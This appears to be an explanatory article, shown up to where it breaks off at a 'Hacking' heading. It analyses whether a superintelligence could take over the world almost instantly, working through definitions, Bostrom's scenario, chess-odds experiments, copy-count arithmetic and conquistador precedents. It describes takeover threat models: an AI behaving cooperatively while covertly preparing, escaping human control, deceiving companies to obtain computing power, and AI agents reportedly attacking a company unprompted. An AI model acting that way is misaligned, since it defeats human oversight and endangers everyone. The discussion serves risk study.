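# Could a superintelligence take over the world almost instantly, and how is the probability estimated?

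## What an instant takeover means and where the idea came from

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event where artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursuing their own goals take control of what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them. Most of the discussion concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of copies of one, that is much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Researchers disagree about how long a takeover would take. Some hold that a superintelligence could seize control within days, or even seconds, of deciding to. Others expect physical limits, human resistance and rival AI systems to slow or defeat an attempt. Several of these researchers also estimate the probability of a takeover, but their estimates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events.

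### Superintelligence, takeover and power

Definitions of superintelligence set a minimum level of ability but no maximum. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes a system that outdoes the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. The term therefore covers systems ranging from somewhat better than every expert to vastly better, and a judgement about how fast a system at one end of that range could act need not hold for a system at the other.

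Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, offers a recent and usable definition of takeover. He gave it in the opening of his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*. In a takeover, AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" the way humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be about as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. On this definition, control depends on what would happen if people resisted, so a takeover could be complete while parliaments still met and passed laws. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after it, but he regards a takeover as the end of human sovereignty even if everyone survives.

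In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (*The Philosophical Quarterly*, 2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses a narrower definition of takeover, which covers only cases in which AI systems actively seize power. This definition excludes cases in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power for themselves. It also excludes a world that AI has made so complicated that people can no longer control it, even though nothing seized control from them.

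Bales then examines the step from AI systems gaining power to humans losing it, which much of the literature takes for granted. The standard argument that AI systems will seek power concerns what philosophers call power-to, the capacity to get things done. Money and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. But one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, and when it is illegitimate, someone always loses out. An argument that infers human disempowerment from AI power-to therefore switches between two notions of power, and is invalid without a further premise, for instance that an AI would want control over people in order to use their labour or to prevent them from switching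 it off.

Bales distinguishes three ways humans might be disempowered. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build decent lives for themselves, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means humanity has no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, which is the closest of the three to Christiano's "call the shots". Bales treats extinction separately. It would very probably bring disenfranchisement with it, but a disenfranchised humanity might live on for a long time. Bales also concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is still speculative.

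### From the intelligence explosion to the same second

The idea that machine ability might rise abruptly goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) introduced the idea of a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea that later writers called the singularity. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a process that Good left implicit, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better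 than its predecessor at AI research. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement and applies the term even to the early stage at which humans still do almost all of the work.

Good's argument is about ability, and more premises are needed to get from ability to control of the world. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied the best-known set. His central term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a lead is large enough depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have sufficed in the year 1000 might not suffice today.

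Bostrom's takeover scenario has four phases, which Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 8* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, summarises.

1. Pre-criticality. Researchers build a "seed" AI, which becomes more and more useful for improving itself.
2. Recursive self-improvement. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, an intelligence explosion follows, and the AI perhaps acquires whatever important abilities it still lacked, such as strategy, persuasion or hacking.
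3. Covert preparation. The AI works out a robust long-term plan, behaves cooperatively for the time being and, if it needs to, escapes from human control.
4. Overt implementation. The AI carries out the plan in the open, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

The third, covert phase has no set length in this scheme and could last an hour or thirty years. Either way, someone who noticed nothing until the fourth phase would say the takeover came without warning. Much of the dispute over "instant" takeover is about whether the covert phase counts as part of the takeover.

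Christiano questioned early on how generally Bostrom's argument applied. In the comments on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano agreed that there were reasons to expect a sudden leap in ability to give a decisive strategic advantage, especially if few people expected it. Without such a leap, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. One example was a company whose share of the world's resources jumps from 0.01% to 90% because the kind of resource it owns suddenly becomes far more valuable. The same change would not matter much if it happened slowly.

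The most extreme statement about speed comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) says that defeat by a sufficiently powerful AI looks "at least as deadly" as all of humanity dropping dead within the same second. This is a claim about how lethal defeat would be, and the second refers only to the final blow. In Yudkowsky's illustration, which relies on molecular nanotechnology, a hidden build-up comes before that blow. The claim also assumes that the system has "sufficiently high cognitive powers" and some channel through which it can affect the world. Yudkowsky thinks that for an AI much smarter than people, producing outputs that humans look at would probably be enough of a channel.

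A reply published by AI Impacts, a research group, accepts for the sake of argument that everyone could die in the same second, but denies that this would mean the AI had won. It argues that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everybody in something like present-day society fell over dead, the AI would probably doom itself as well. This is a good objection to the scenario of simultaneous deaths taken alone, but a weaker one to the full argument in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky has the system first gain overpowering capabilities that do not depend on human infrastructure. The real disagreement is then about whether an AI could come to do without people, and how long that would take. If it still needed them, the deaths would be an extinction but not a takeover, because no AI would be left running to take control.

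In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a far less dramatic scenario. People delegate more and more cognitive work to AI systems because no alternative is comparably efficient. If those systems' goals conflict with human goals, it is as though every human had ten bad employees. By default, the AI systems also run most of the militaries that matter. The world then "will gradually drift off the rails". Christiano compared humanity to a very rich person who keeps giving subordinates instructions, finds that nothing ever comes of them, and never learns who is responsible. In this scenario, violent conflict arises mainly if people notice and push back hard.

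In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues named a later version of this idea gradual disempowerment. *Human empowerment in an AI society* summarises it as a process in which the economy, the state and culture need people less and less and gradually stop serving them, with no conquest by a rogue superintelligence. Whether that is a takeover depends on the definition. Christiano's 2026 wording covers it if the AI systems end up deciding what happens and nobody can stop them, whereas Bales's covers it only if the systems actively seize something at some point. Someone who thinks the gradual route is by far the most likely could therefore report a high or a low probability of takeover while expecting the same future.

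### Takeoff speed and takeover lag

"Fast" can describe two durations. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Takeover lag is the time from the arrival of an AI able to take over to the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer reverse the loss of control, whether or not anyone has noticed. The lag includes any time the AI waits before acting.

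Christiano and Yudkowsky's disagreements about speed are often about takeoff. In the interview with Filan, Christiano guessed that it would take one to five years to get from AI systems that double human productivity to AI systems that make human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of it taking only one month, but neither figure is an estimate of takeover lag.

A fast takeoff can be followed by a very long lag before a takeover. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that a digital system with no natural lifespan gains a good deal from patience, and might prefer to act covertly and with restraint over a period much longer than humans usually plan for. A slow takeoff can also lead to a fast takeover, a possibility that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, put into the title of his 2019 essay, *Soft takeoff can still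 lead to decisive strategic advantage*. If AI improves steadily over fifteen years, governments and firms could gradually hand over logistics, finance and weapons to it. By the time a system could take over, there may be very little left to take, and taking the rest might require only an afternoon.

Mixed cases are also possible. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, listed four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage, including a gradual transfer of power, and noted that the gradual way does not rule out the others. An AI that had slowly become very powerful might still find a way to become far more powerful. Evidence about takeoff therefore bears on the lag only indirectly. A slow takeoff gives people time to build defences, which should lengthen the lag, but also time to hand over control, which should shorten it.

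### The choices that fix the question

The question "Could a superintelligence take over the world almost instantly?" is too vague to have a probability. "Could" includes anything the laws of physics allow, and several other points must be settled before a number would mean much.

A definition of takeover has to settle what counts as control. Christiano's test mentions individuals such as you, me or the president, but no individual can stop the US military either, whereas a large enough coalition of voters or states perhaps could. A test for the point of no return therefore has to be stricter and consider whether people would fail even if they acted together. Some philosophers count the bare ability to control people as domination, which would include an AI that could overrule humanity but never does. Bales concentrates on control that the AI exercises, partly because the bare ability would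 follow almost directly from the assumption that AI systems are very capable, very numerous and in charge of crucial military and economic systems.

How far the AI exceeds human intelligence matters, though perhaps not in a simple way. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had likened the gap between a superintelligent computer and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Bales adds that a weak system cannot gain power over people, while an extremely strong one may have no reason to control them, because it may have little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger. It might still transform the world around them,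 which carries its own risks. On this view, the danger of domination is greatest somewhere between these extremes.

Having many copies can partly make up for an AI system's lower ability. Rendall and colleagues note that AI systems able to copy themselves could come to far outnumber people. Christiano's 2021 example had 100 billion AI systems alongside 10 billion humans, with each system only about as able as a human. A single brilliant copy on one machine would lack this advantage in numbers, so estimates should specify which case they cover.

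How quickly an AI could take over also depends on what it is already connected to. An AI inside a sealed data centre must first get out or get somebody to act for it, while an AI that already writes a company's software and answers its customers does not. This is a separate question from where the AI was trained, though people sometimes confuse the two. In the interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have capabilities that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. That claim is about the system's abilities and leaves open what it would have access to at the time of a takeover.

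Forecasters also have to decide whether to assume that one AI system is far ahead of all others or that several are roughly level. If they assume several, they should state whether those systems would oppose one another or cooperate. Forecasters can safely assume a lone leader over one week but not over ten years, because rivals may catch up. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky supposed that two years after the leading developer has the capability to destroy the world, five more will have it.

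The last choice is when the clock starts and stops. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things to which people may be measuring the time when they talk about AI timelines (a timeline, used strictly, is a probability distribution over the date at which a stated level of AI arrives):

1. the development of an AI system with particular capabilities;
2. some effect in the physical world;
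3. the point of no return;
4. the stage at which AI has taken over AI research and humans are in practice out of the loop;
5. a visible takeover, with the AI systems clearly in charge;
6. the death of every human being.

A takeover lag runs from an event of type 1 to the event of type 3. Measuring the same history from 1 to 5 gives a longer time, and measuring only the open conflict usually gives a much shorter one. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that for practical purposes the point of no return is the date that matters, and that it might come years before the classic milestones. He defines it a little differently from Mowshowitz, as the day when the people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come before the day when nobody at all can change the outcome.

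Mowshowitz also doubts that control will be lost at one particular moment. He expects the ability to change course to decline gradually, though he still finds it useful to speak of a point. If the loss of control is spread over a month, there is no fact about whether it took a second or an hour, and "instant" can only mean something like "within the month".

With these choices made, the vague question can become a precise one:

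> A developer starts running an AI system that outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. It runs as a million copies with ordinary internet access, and no other developer has anything close to it. What is the probability that, within seven days of that start, AI systems will be pursuing their own goals and the world's governments, acting together, will be unable to stop them?

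Other settings would be just as legitimate. Someone interested in the same-second claim might assume a higher level of ability and measure time from the first open act, and should expect a different probability estimate.

### Conditional probability and a small example

The precise question starts with a supposition, so its answer is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing assuming that another is true. The probability of A given B is P(A and B) divided by P(B), which is the share of B cases in which A also happens. The same person's conditional and unconditional figures can differ greatly. Christiano told Filan in 2021 that failure to align AI, meaning failure to make it try to do what people want, makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He clarified that this figure did not assume the failure, and that if alignment failed as badly as possible, the loss would be close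 to 100%. (These are expected losses of humanity's potential, which are not quite the same as probabilities of takeover, but the gap arises in the same way.) The "coin flip" chance of a takeover within three years that Wells reports from Toronto is also conditional, since it assumes that AI development continues as rapidly as possible.

An estimate of the probability of takeover depends mainly on two conditional probabilities. The attempt probability, *a*, is the chance that a superintelligence attempts a takeover, given that it is able to. The success probability, *s*, is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Estimating the probability of a fast takeover also requires the share of successful takeovers in which the takeover lag is short enough.

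Suppose, purely for illustration, that *a* is 0.2, that *s* is 0.5, and that one successful takeover in ten has a lag of seven days or less. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each contain the system in the precise question. In 200 of them it makes an attempt, and in 100 of those the attempt succeeds. In 10 of those 100 the point of no return comes within the week. As a formula:

P(takeover within seven days, given the system) = *a* × *s* × P(lag of seven days or less, given success) = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

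Three people could use these figures to report "the probability of an AI takeover" as 50%, 10% and 1% without disagreeing about anything. All three numbers leave out the chance that such a system exists by a given date, which a forecast for that date would have to include.

The example also shows why a high *s* is not evidence of a fast takeover. An AI that waited twenty years until it was nearly certain to succeed would raise *s* towards 1 without raising the seven-day figure.

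## Judging how large the AI's advantage would be

The success probability, *s*, depends on how much superior intelligence would help an AI against people who start with almost everything else, including land, factories, armies and power stations. Nobody has observed such a contest, so researchers argue from games, history and the number of copies of the AI a developer could run.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

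Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. If a superintelligence had as large an advantage over humans as humans have over chimpanzees, *s* would be close to 1, and we could estimate it without knowing how the AI would win.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls the analogy false in many ways. Vinding argues that modern humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having symbolic language and cumulative culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. On this view, gaining these was a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated. The philosopher Neil Levy also credits human success to cumulative culture, and thinks that AI systems relying on processing power alone are unlikely to outcompete people intellectually. But Levy grants that nothing prevents AI systems from having culture. This is a large concession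 because language models learn from an enormous written record of human culture, and so begin with much of what chimpanzees lack. The objection shows that AI would not necessarily have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, but it does not limit how large the advantage could be.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues for a large gap without relying on the comparison with chimpanzees. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that developers can sometimes multiply an AI's computing power by ten by plugging in more chips. Human brains could not evolve to be larger this easily, because a larger brain needs a wider birth canal. MIRI's main example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never having won a match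 against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days.

These are good reasons to doubt that AI would stall at human level. They are weaker evidence about how much power AI would have over the world, because AlphaGo Zero could practise against itself in a perfect simulation of Go, and nobody has one of world politics.

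### Predicting the winner of a chess game

In an early essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argued that weak chess players who believe Garry Kasparov is brilliant can predict that he would beat them, even though they cannot predict his moves. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same point about the chess program Stockfish in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They could not predict Stockfish's moves without being as good at chess as Stockfish, but they could easily predict that it would beat them.

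A second page of the supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, makes this more precise with the idea of relative efficiency. Alice is instrumentally efficient relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways Alice is failing to reach her goals. Alice may still make mistakes, but Bob cannot find them. If a superintelligence were efficient in this sense relative to all of humanity, it would already have dealt with any flaw that people could see in its plan.

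The chess argument is a fair answer to anyone who says that a takeover is impossible because nobody can describe one in detail. But people are confident about Stockfish because chess programs have played a great many games from equal positions, and there is no such record for takeovers. How much skill matters also varies from game to game. In noughts and crosses, an attentive child can draw against any possible computer. The chess argument applies to a takeover only if the contest rewards skill as chess does and the AI's starting position is not already lost.

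### Chess with missing pieces

Chess players can measure how much skill a bad position cancels out by playing at "odds", where the stronger player starts with a piece missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds games against Stockfish to test how far intelligence makes up for a lack of resources.

On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, a player who is *D* points weaker has an expected score of

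1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Stockfish is rated 3549 and titotal about 1100, so *D* is 2449 and titotal's expected score is about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. Without two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about fifty games to win one.

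Whether an amateur with an extra queen can beat a superhuman chess program turned out to depend on the program. Stockfish chooses its moves as though its opponent will reply perfectly, so it does little to set traps when it is a queen down. Developers connected with another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions specifically to play people from a material disadvantage. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a human now needs to be close to the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the version that gives up its queen. An 1100-rated player would have very little chance.

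| Human players | Program and missing piece | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|
| titotal, rated about 1100 | Stockfish, queen | lost about 90% of games |
| titotal, rated about 1100 | Stockfish, rook | lost about 2% of games |
| Jerusalem field, average 2166, slow games | Leela, rook | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714, fast games | Leela, rook | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |

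The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost fast matches to these programs by 14 to 2 with an extra knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook, as Kaufman reported in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. The handicap does help the human, though. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public contest in which the program gave up its queen for a knight. Titled players played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only one, the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

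Two of these findings bear on *s*. First, a test against an opponent that does not exploit human error will understate what a superintelligence could do from a bad position. Second, people defend an advantage much better when they have time to think, so a sudden takeover attempt would make it harder for them to defend theirs. According to Leela Chess Zero, humans at rook odds play about 600 Elo points better in slow games than in fast ones, somewhat more than the usual estimate of 500 for ordinary chess.

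Chess remains a poor model in other ways. Both players see the whole board and know that a game is in progress, whereas an AI could prepare for months before anyone knew there was a contest. People could also keep secrets, such as how they monitor the AI. titotal thinks, probably rightly, that secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. Practical obstacles would reduce that advantage, because a chess move takes effect at once and without fail, while a real plan depends on deliveries, machines and people who may not do as they promised.

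The starting position could also be far worse than a missing queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's armed forces while it still relied on humans for its electricity and servers. One reader of titotal's post replied that no superintelligence would let people discover the fight until it had guaranteed victory. That is reasonable to expect of a clever and patient system. But a high *s* then depends on the AI waiting, which makes a takeover within days of its arrival less likely.

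### Counting the copies

Another argument for a high *s* does not depend on superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will own or rent enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies.

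If *C* is the number of operations used in training, *r* the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and *t* the number of seconds in a year (about 3.15 × 10^7), the number of copies that the same amount of computing could run for a year is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *t*)

Karnofsky takes *C* as 10^30 and *r* as 10^14. Dividing *C* by *r* gives 10^16 seconds of running time, enough to run about 317 million copies for a year, which he rounds to 300 million. This is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population of five billion.

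Both inputs come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimated AI's computing needs by comparison with biology, and both are adjusted for an early arrival, around 2036. The running cost is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and the training figure is about ten times her central estimate of what would be available by then. Each of these choices multiplies the number of copies by ten. Karnofsky adds that Cotra's central assumptions taken together would give an even larger number, since they imply a later date and a bigger training run. For a system that arrives sooner or more cheaply, the number falls quickly:

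| Operations used in training | Operations per second per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^29 | 10^15 | 3.2 million |
| 10^28 | 10^15 | 317,000 |

The bottom row is close to a figure for a real system. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. That number reflects how many copies customers were using, so it is not a maximum.

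The formula gives a total amount of work, but the number of copies that can run at once depends on the hardware. A developer that spread 10^30 operations over a full year of training could run 317 million copies simultaneously. One that did the same training in 100 days must have faster hardware, and could run about 1.2 billion. Over a seven-day takeover, the copies would do roughly 6 million years of work in the first case and 22 million in the second, if each worked at human speed without stopping. These estimates may be too high, because hardware often does less useful work per second when it generates text than when it trains a model.

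A large number of AI systems is less useful if they all have the same weaknesses. Three hundred million copies of one system could all miss the same thing, and people who found a way to detect or mislead one copy might be able to do it to all of them. Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the AI systems coordinate against humanity, and he accepts that humans could shut down servers. He argues that the AI systems would first acquire property and computers beyond human reach, either with the help of human allies or by deceiving the companies that run them. A population of that size would plausibly manage this eventually, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it could do so in a week. If the attempt became obvious too early, people could still attack the places where most of the hardware was.

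### Whether an AI needs a civilisation

Some critics think numbers matter so much that an AI would have to grow into something like a civilisation before it could be dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is true of humans but may not be true of AI, since one copy could be far more capable than one person. Even if numbers did matter, many copies could be running quickly, because a developer can copy a trained AI onto every suitable computer it has, whereas raising a human takes decades. They therefore expect that once an AI exists that could take over with a million copies, a million copies would soon be running.

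The reply is convincing about minds, at least while there are spare computers to copy them onto, but more speculative about physical industry. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI could use human infrastructure until it had built something better, and so would never need to create a supply chain from nothing. The AI would then not need to start with a civilisation of its own, but it would still depend on people's power stations and factories until it had replaced them. During that time, people would have to keep running them or lose control of them.

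### The conquistadors as precedents

A few times in history, a small force with modest advantages has beaten a much larger one. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses three of these cases to argue that an AI might not need godlike technology, or more power than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses, and two years later ruled the capital of an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at their first meeting. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and in several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these conquests. If Cortés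 had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo suggests that the Europeans also had cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. An AI might get the same benefit from its intelligence.

Many historians would object to this framing. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews eight recent books and calls it misleading to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated huge empires. Most of the soldiers were not Spanish. The archaeologist Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, argues that the conquest would have been impossible without local allies, above all the people of Tlaxcala, who supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, shelter and knowledge of the country. These allies had their own political aims. Stefan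 Rinke, one of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of the Aztec capital as the culmination of a larger war among Mesoamerican peoples.

Kokotajlo's own figures are consistent with this. By the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 on the other side, so the war was between two large armies. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's argument, because he counts winning over allies as the main skill involved and imagines humans with AI advisers defeating other humans. But it means the precedent supports a high *s* for an AI that can recruit a large part of humanity and still end up in charge, and it provides little evidence about an AI acting alone.

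Disease is the other objection. Smallpox reached central Mexico in the spring of 1520. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, rejects the historian Francis Brooks's claim that the epidemic was mild. It killed the ruler Cuitlahuactzin, whose forces had driven Cortés out of the capital that June, when Cuitlahuactzin had been in power for only eighty days. His young successor had no time to secure the loyalty of subject towns, and Cortés won them over one by one. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The best evidence for withdrawing it is Afonso, the only one of these conquerors who succeeded without a plague. However, his aim was also the most limited, since he wanted ports and never tried to conquer the empires behind them.

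Failed expeditions should be counted too. Pánfilo de Narváez, whose much larger force Cortés defeated in 1520, later led an expedition to Florida in which nearly everyone died. The precedents make it unreasonable to set *s* near zero merely because the AI would start out small. But none of the conquests was close to instant. Cortés needed two years, Afonso about seven, and the Spanish took until 1572 to fully control Peru.

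### When more intelligence stops helping

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects very capable AI in very large numbers, but he expects other things to hold it back. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Amodei applies the same reasoning to the "marginal returns to intelligence", asking how much a little more intelligence helps with a given task and what else is in short supply.

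A simple production function shows how strong this effect could be. Let *P* be physical resources, *I* be intelligence, and output be

*Y* = 2*PI* / (*P* + *I*)

With *P* and *I* both at 1, output is 1. Raising *I* to 10 gives 1.82, and raising it to 100 gives 1.98. Output stays below 2 however high *I* goes, unless *P* also rises. This formula assumes that intelligence is a poor substitute for physical resources. If it were a good substitute, output could keep growing without limit as intelligence increased. Economists do not know which assumption suits a superintelligence.

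The best reply is that *P* can change. An AI could use its intelligence to earn money, find allies and build machines, and Amodei himself expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time. A takeover is also a contest, so a modest advantage over the other side may be enough. Diminishing returns are therefore a better argument against a takeover within a week, when *P* can hardly change, than against one over ten years. Amodei does not treat them as a reason for calm, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* he identifies the same level of AI as the one that raises concerns for civilisation.

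Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, draw a related distinction between intelligence and power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Power is the ability to change one's surroundings, and a highly intelligent system may have little of it. The distinction is a useful correction to arguments that equate the two, but people can give a system power, and a system that is good at persuasion or hacking may be able to acquire some. An estimate of the AI's advantage therefore depends partly on what it can already control, which the distinction doesn't settle.

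### Limits of computation and prediction

Some calculations are too large for any computer. Storing an exact quantum description of *n* electrons on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction takes about 10^(3*n*) numbers. For 27 electrons that is 10^81, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and have to test in a laboratory whether they were good enough. An AI whose plan depended on new chemistry or new machines would probably need experiments too, which take time and can attract attention.

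Prediction has a similar limit. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who says that uncertainty in forecasts accumulates quickly until things become "too misty to compute". If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because error grows a thousandfold in about ten doublings.

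Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but they claim that people could not tell in which direction it would be wrong, and so could not exploit its errors. An AI also need not foresee events a year ahead if it can watch what happens and adjust, and it can choose actions whose results are easy to predict. People sail across oceans this way, without forecasting every wave. This approach works best when there is time to correct mistakes, so a plan that has to succeed in a single day needs much more accurate predictions than one that leaves time to recover from setbacks.

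### One agent against many specialists

The blogger who played the odds games against Stockfish has argued elsewhere that the best AI systems may be specialised, as the best human workers are. A general system would then be like a manager who passes jobs to expert programs, and if it rebelled, humans could replace it without losing much. Other sceptics add that to control the world, one agent would have to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, engineering and much else, and no human excels at all of these. If AI talent is divided up in the same way, no single system could outdo a society of specialists.

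Part of this objection disappears once *s* is defined properly, because *s* assumes a superintelligence, which by definition already exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Doubts about whether anyone will build such a system belong in a different part of the forecast. Specialised AI systems on the human side might still outperform it, but that is a question about rivals. General AI systems have also tended to improve at many tasks together as developers scaled them up, and a developer could train different copies of one system for different jobs.

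An AI may not need to be best at everything to take over the world. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish beats every human at chess without understanding every position better than every human does. The comparison holds only if a takeover attempt can avoid the AI's weak points. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, warns that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Such failures do not prove a lack of intelligence in general, but one at the wrong moment could expose a takeover attempt.

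### From the arguments to a range for *s*

An estimator can turn these arguments into a probability by dividing the possibilities into cases. Two factors matter in nearly every argument above: how far the AI exceeds human ability, and what it controls when people begin to resist. The figures below illustrate the method and don't yet account for rival AI systems.

| Success probability | Poor starting position | Good starting position |
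|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better than the best humans | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Vastly better | 0.30 | 0.95 |

An AI in a poor position still depends on servers that its opponents can switch off, while one in a good position has hardware out of their reach, human allies and access to important systems. If the estimator thinks the two levels of ability are equally likely, and the two positions are equally likely at either level, *s* is the average of the four cells, about 0.42.

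The estimate of *s* depends somewhat more on the probability of a good starting position than on the probability of vast superiority. Raising the first alone from 10% to 90% increases *s* from 0.21 to 0.62, while the same change in the second increases it from 0.25 to 0.58. Raising both together increases *s* from 0.09 to 0.83, a range about as wide as the disagreement among people who debate the question.

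On these figures, the starting position affects *s* most, and the odds games and the conquests give some support for this. But the ranking depends on the lower left cell. Yudkowsky would presumably put a number close to 1 there, because he thinks a vastly superior mind would find a way out of almost any position. With 0.90 in that cell, the level of ability matters far more than the starting position, and changing it raises *s* from 0.28 to 0.85. Someone who gives more weight to diminishing returns and the need for experiments would keep the number in that cell low.

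The two assumptions are not really independent either, because a more capable AI would be better at improving its position before anyone opposed it. An estimator who allows time for this should put more weight on the right-hand column. To take over within seven days of its arrival, the AI would have to rely on roughly the position its developer and customers had already given it.

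## Comparing the needed abilities with what AI systems can do now

How strong that position would be depends partly on what AI systems can already do. Takeover arguments rely most often on hacking, persuasion, unauthorised cooperation between AI systems and control of machines in the physical world. Researchers measured hacking and persuasion in 2026, and in July of that year several hundred AI agents attacked a real company without any human telling them to. None of these systems was a superintelligence, so the results are only indirect evidence about *s*.

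### Hacking

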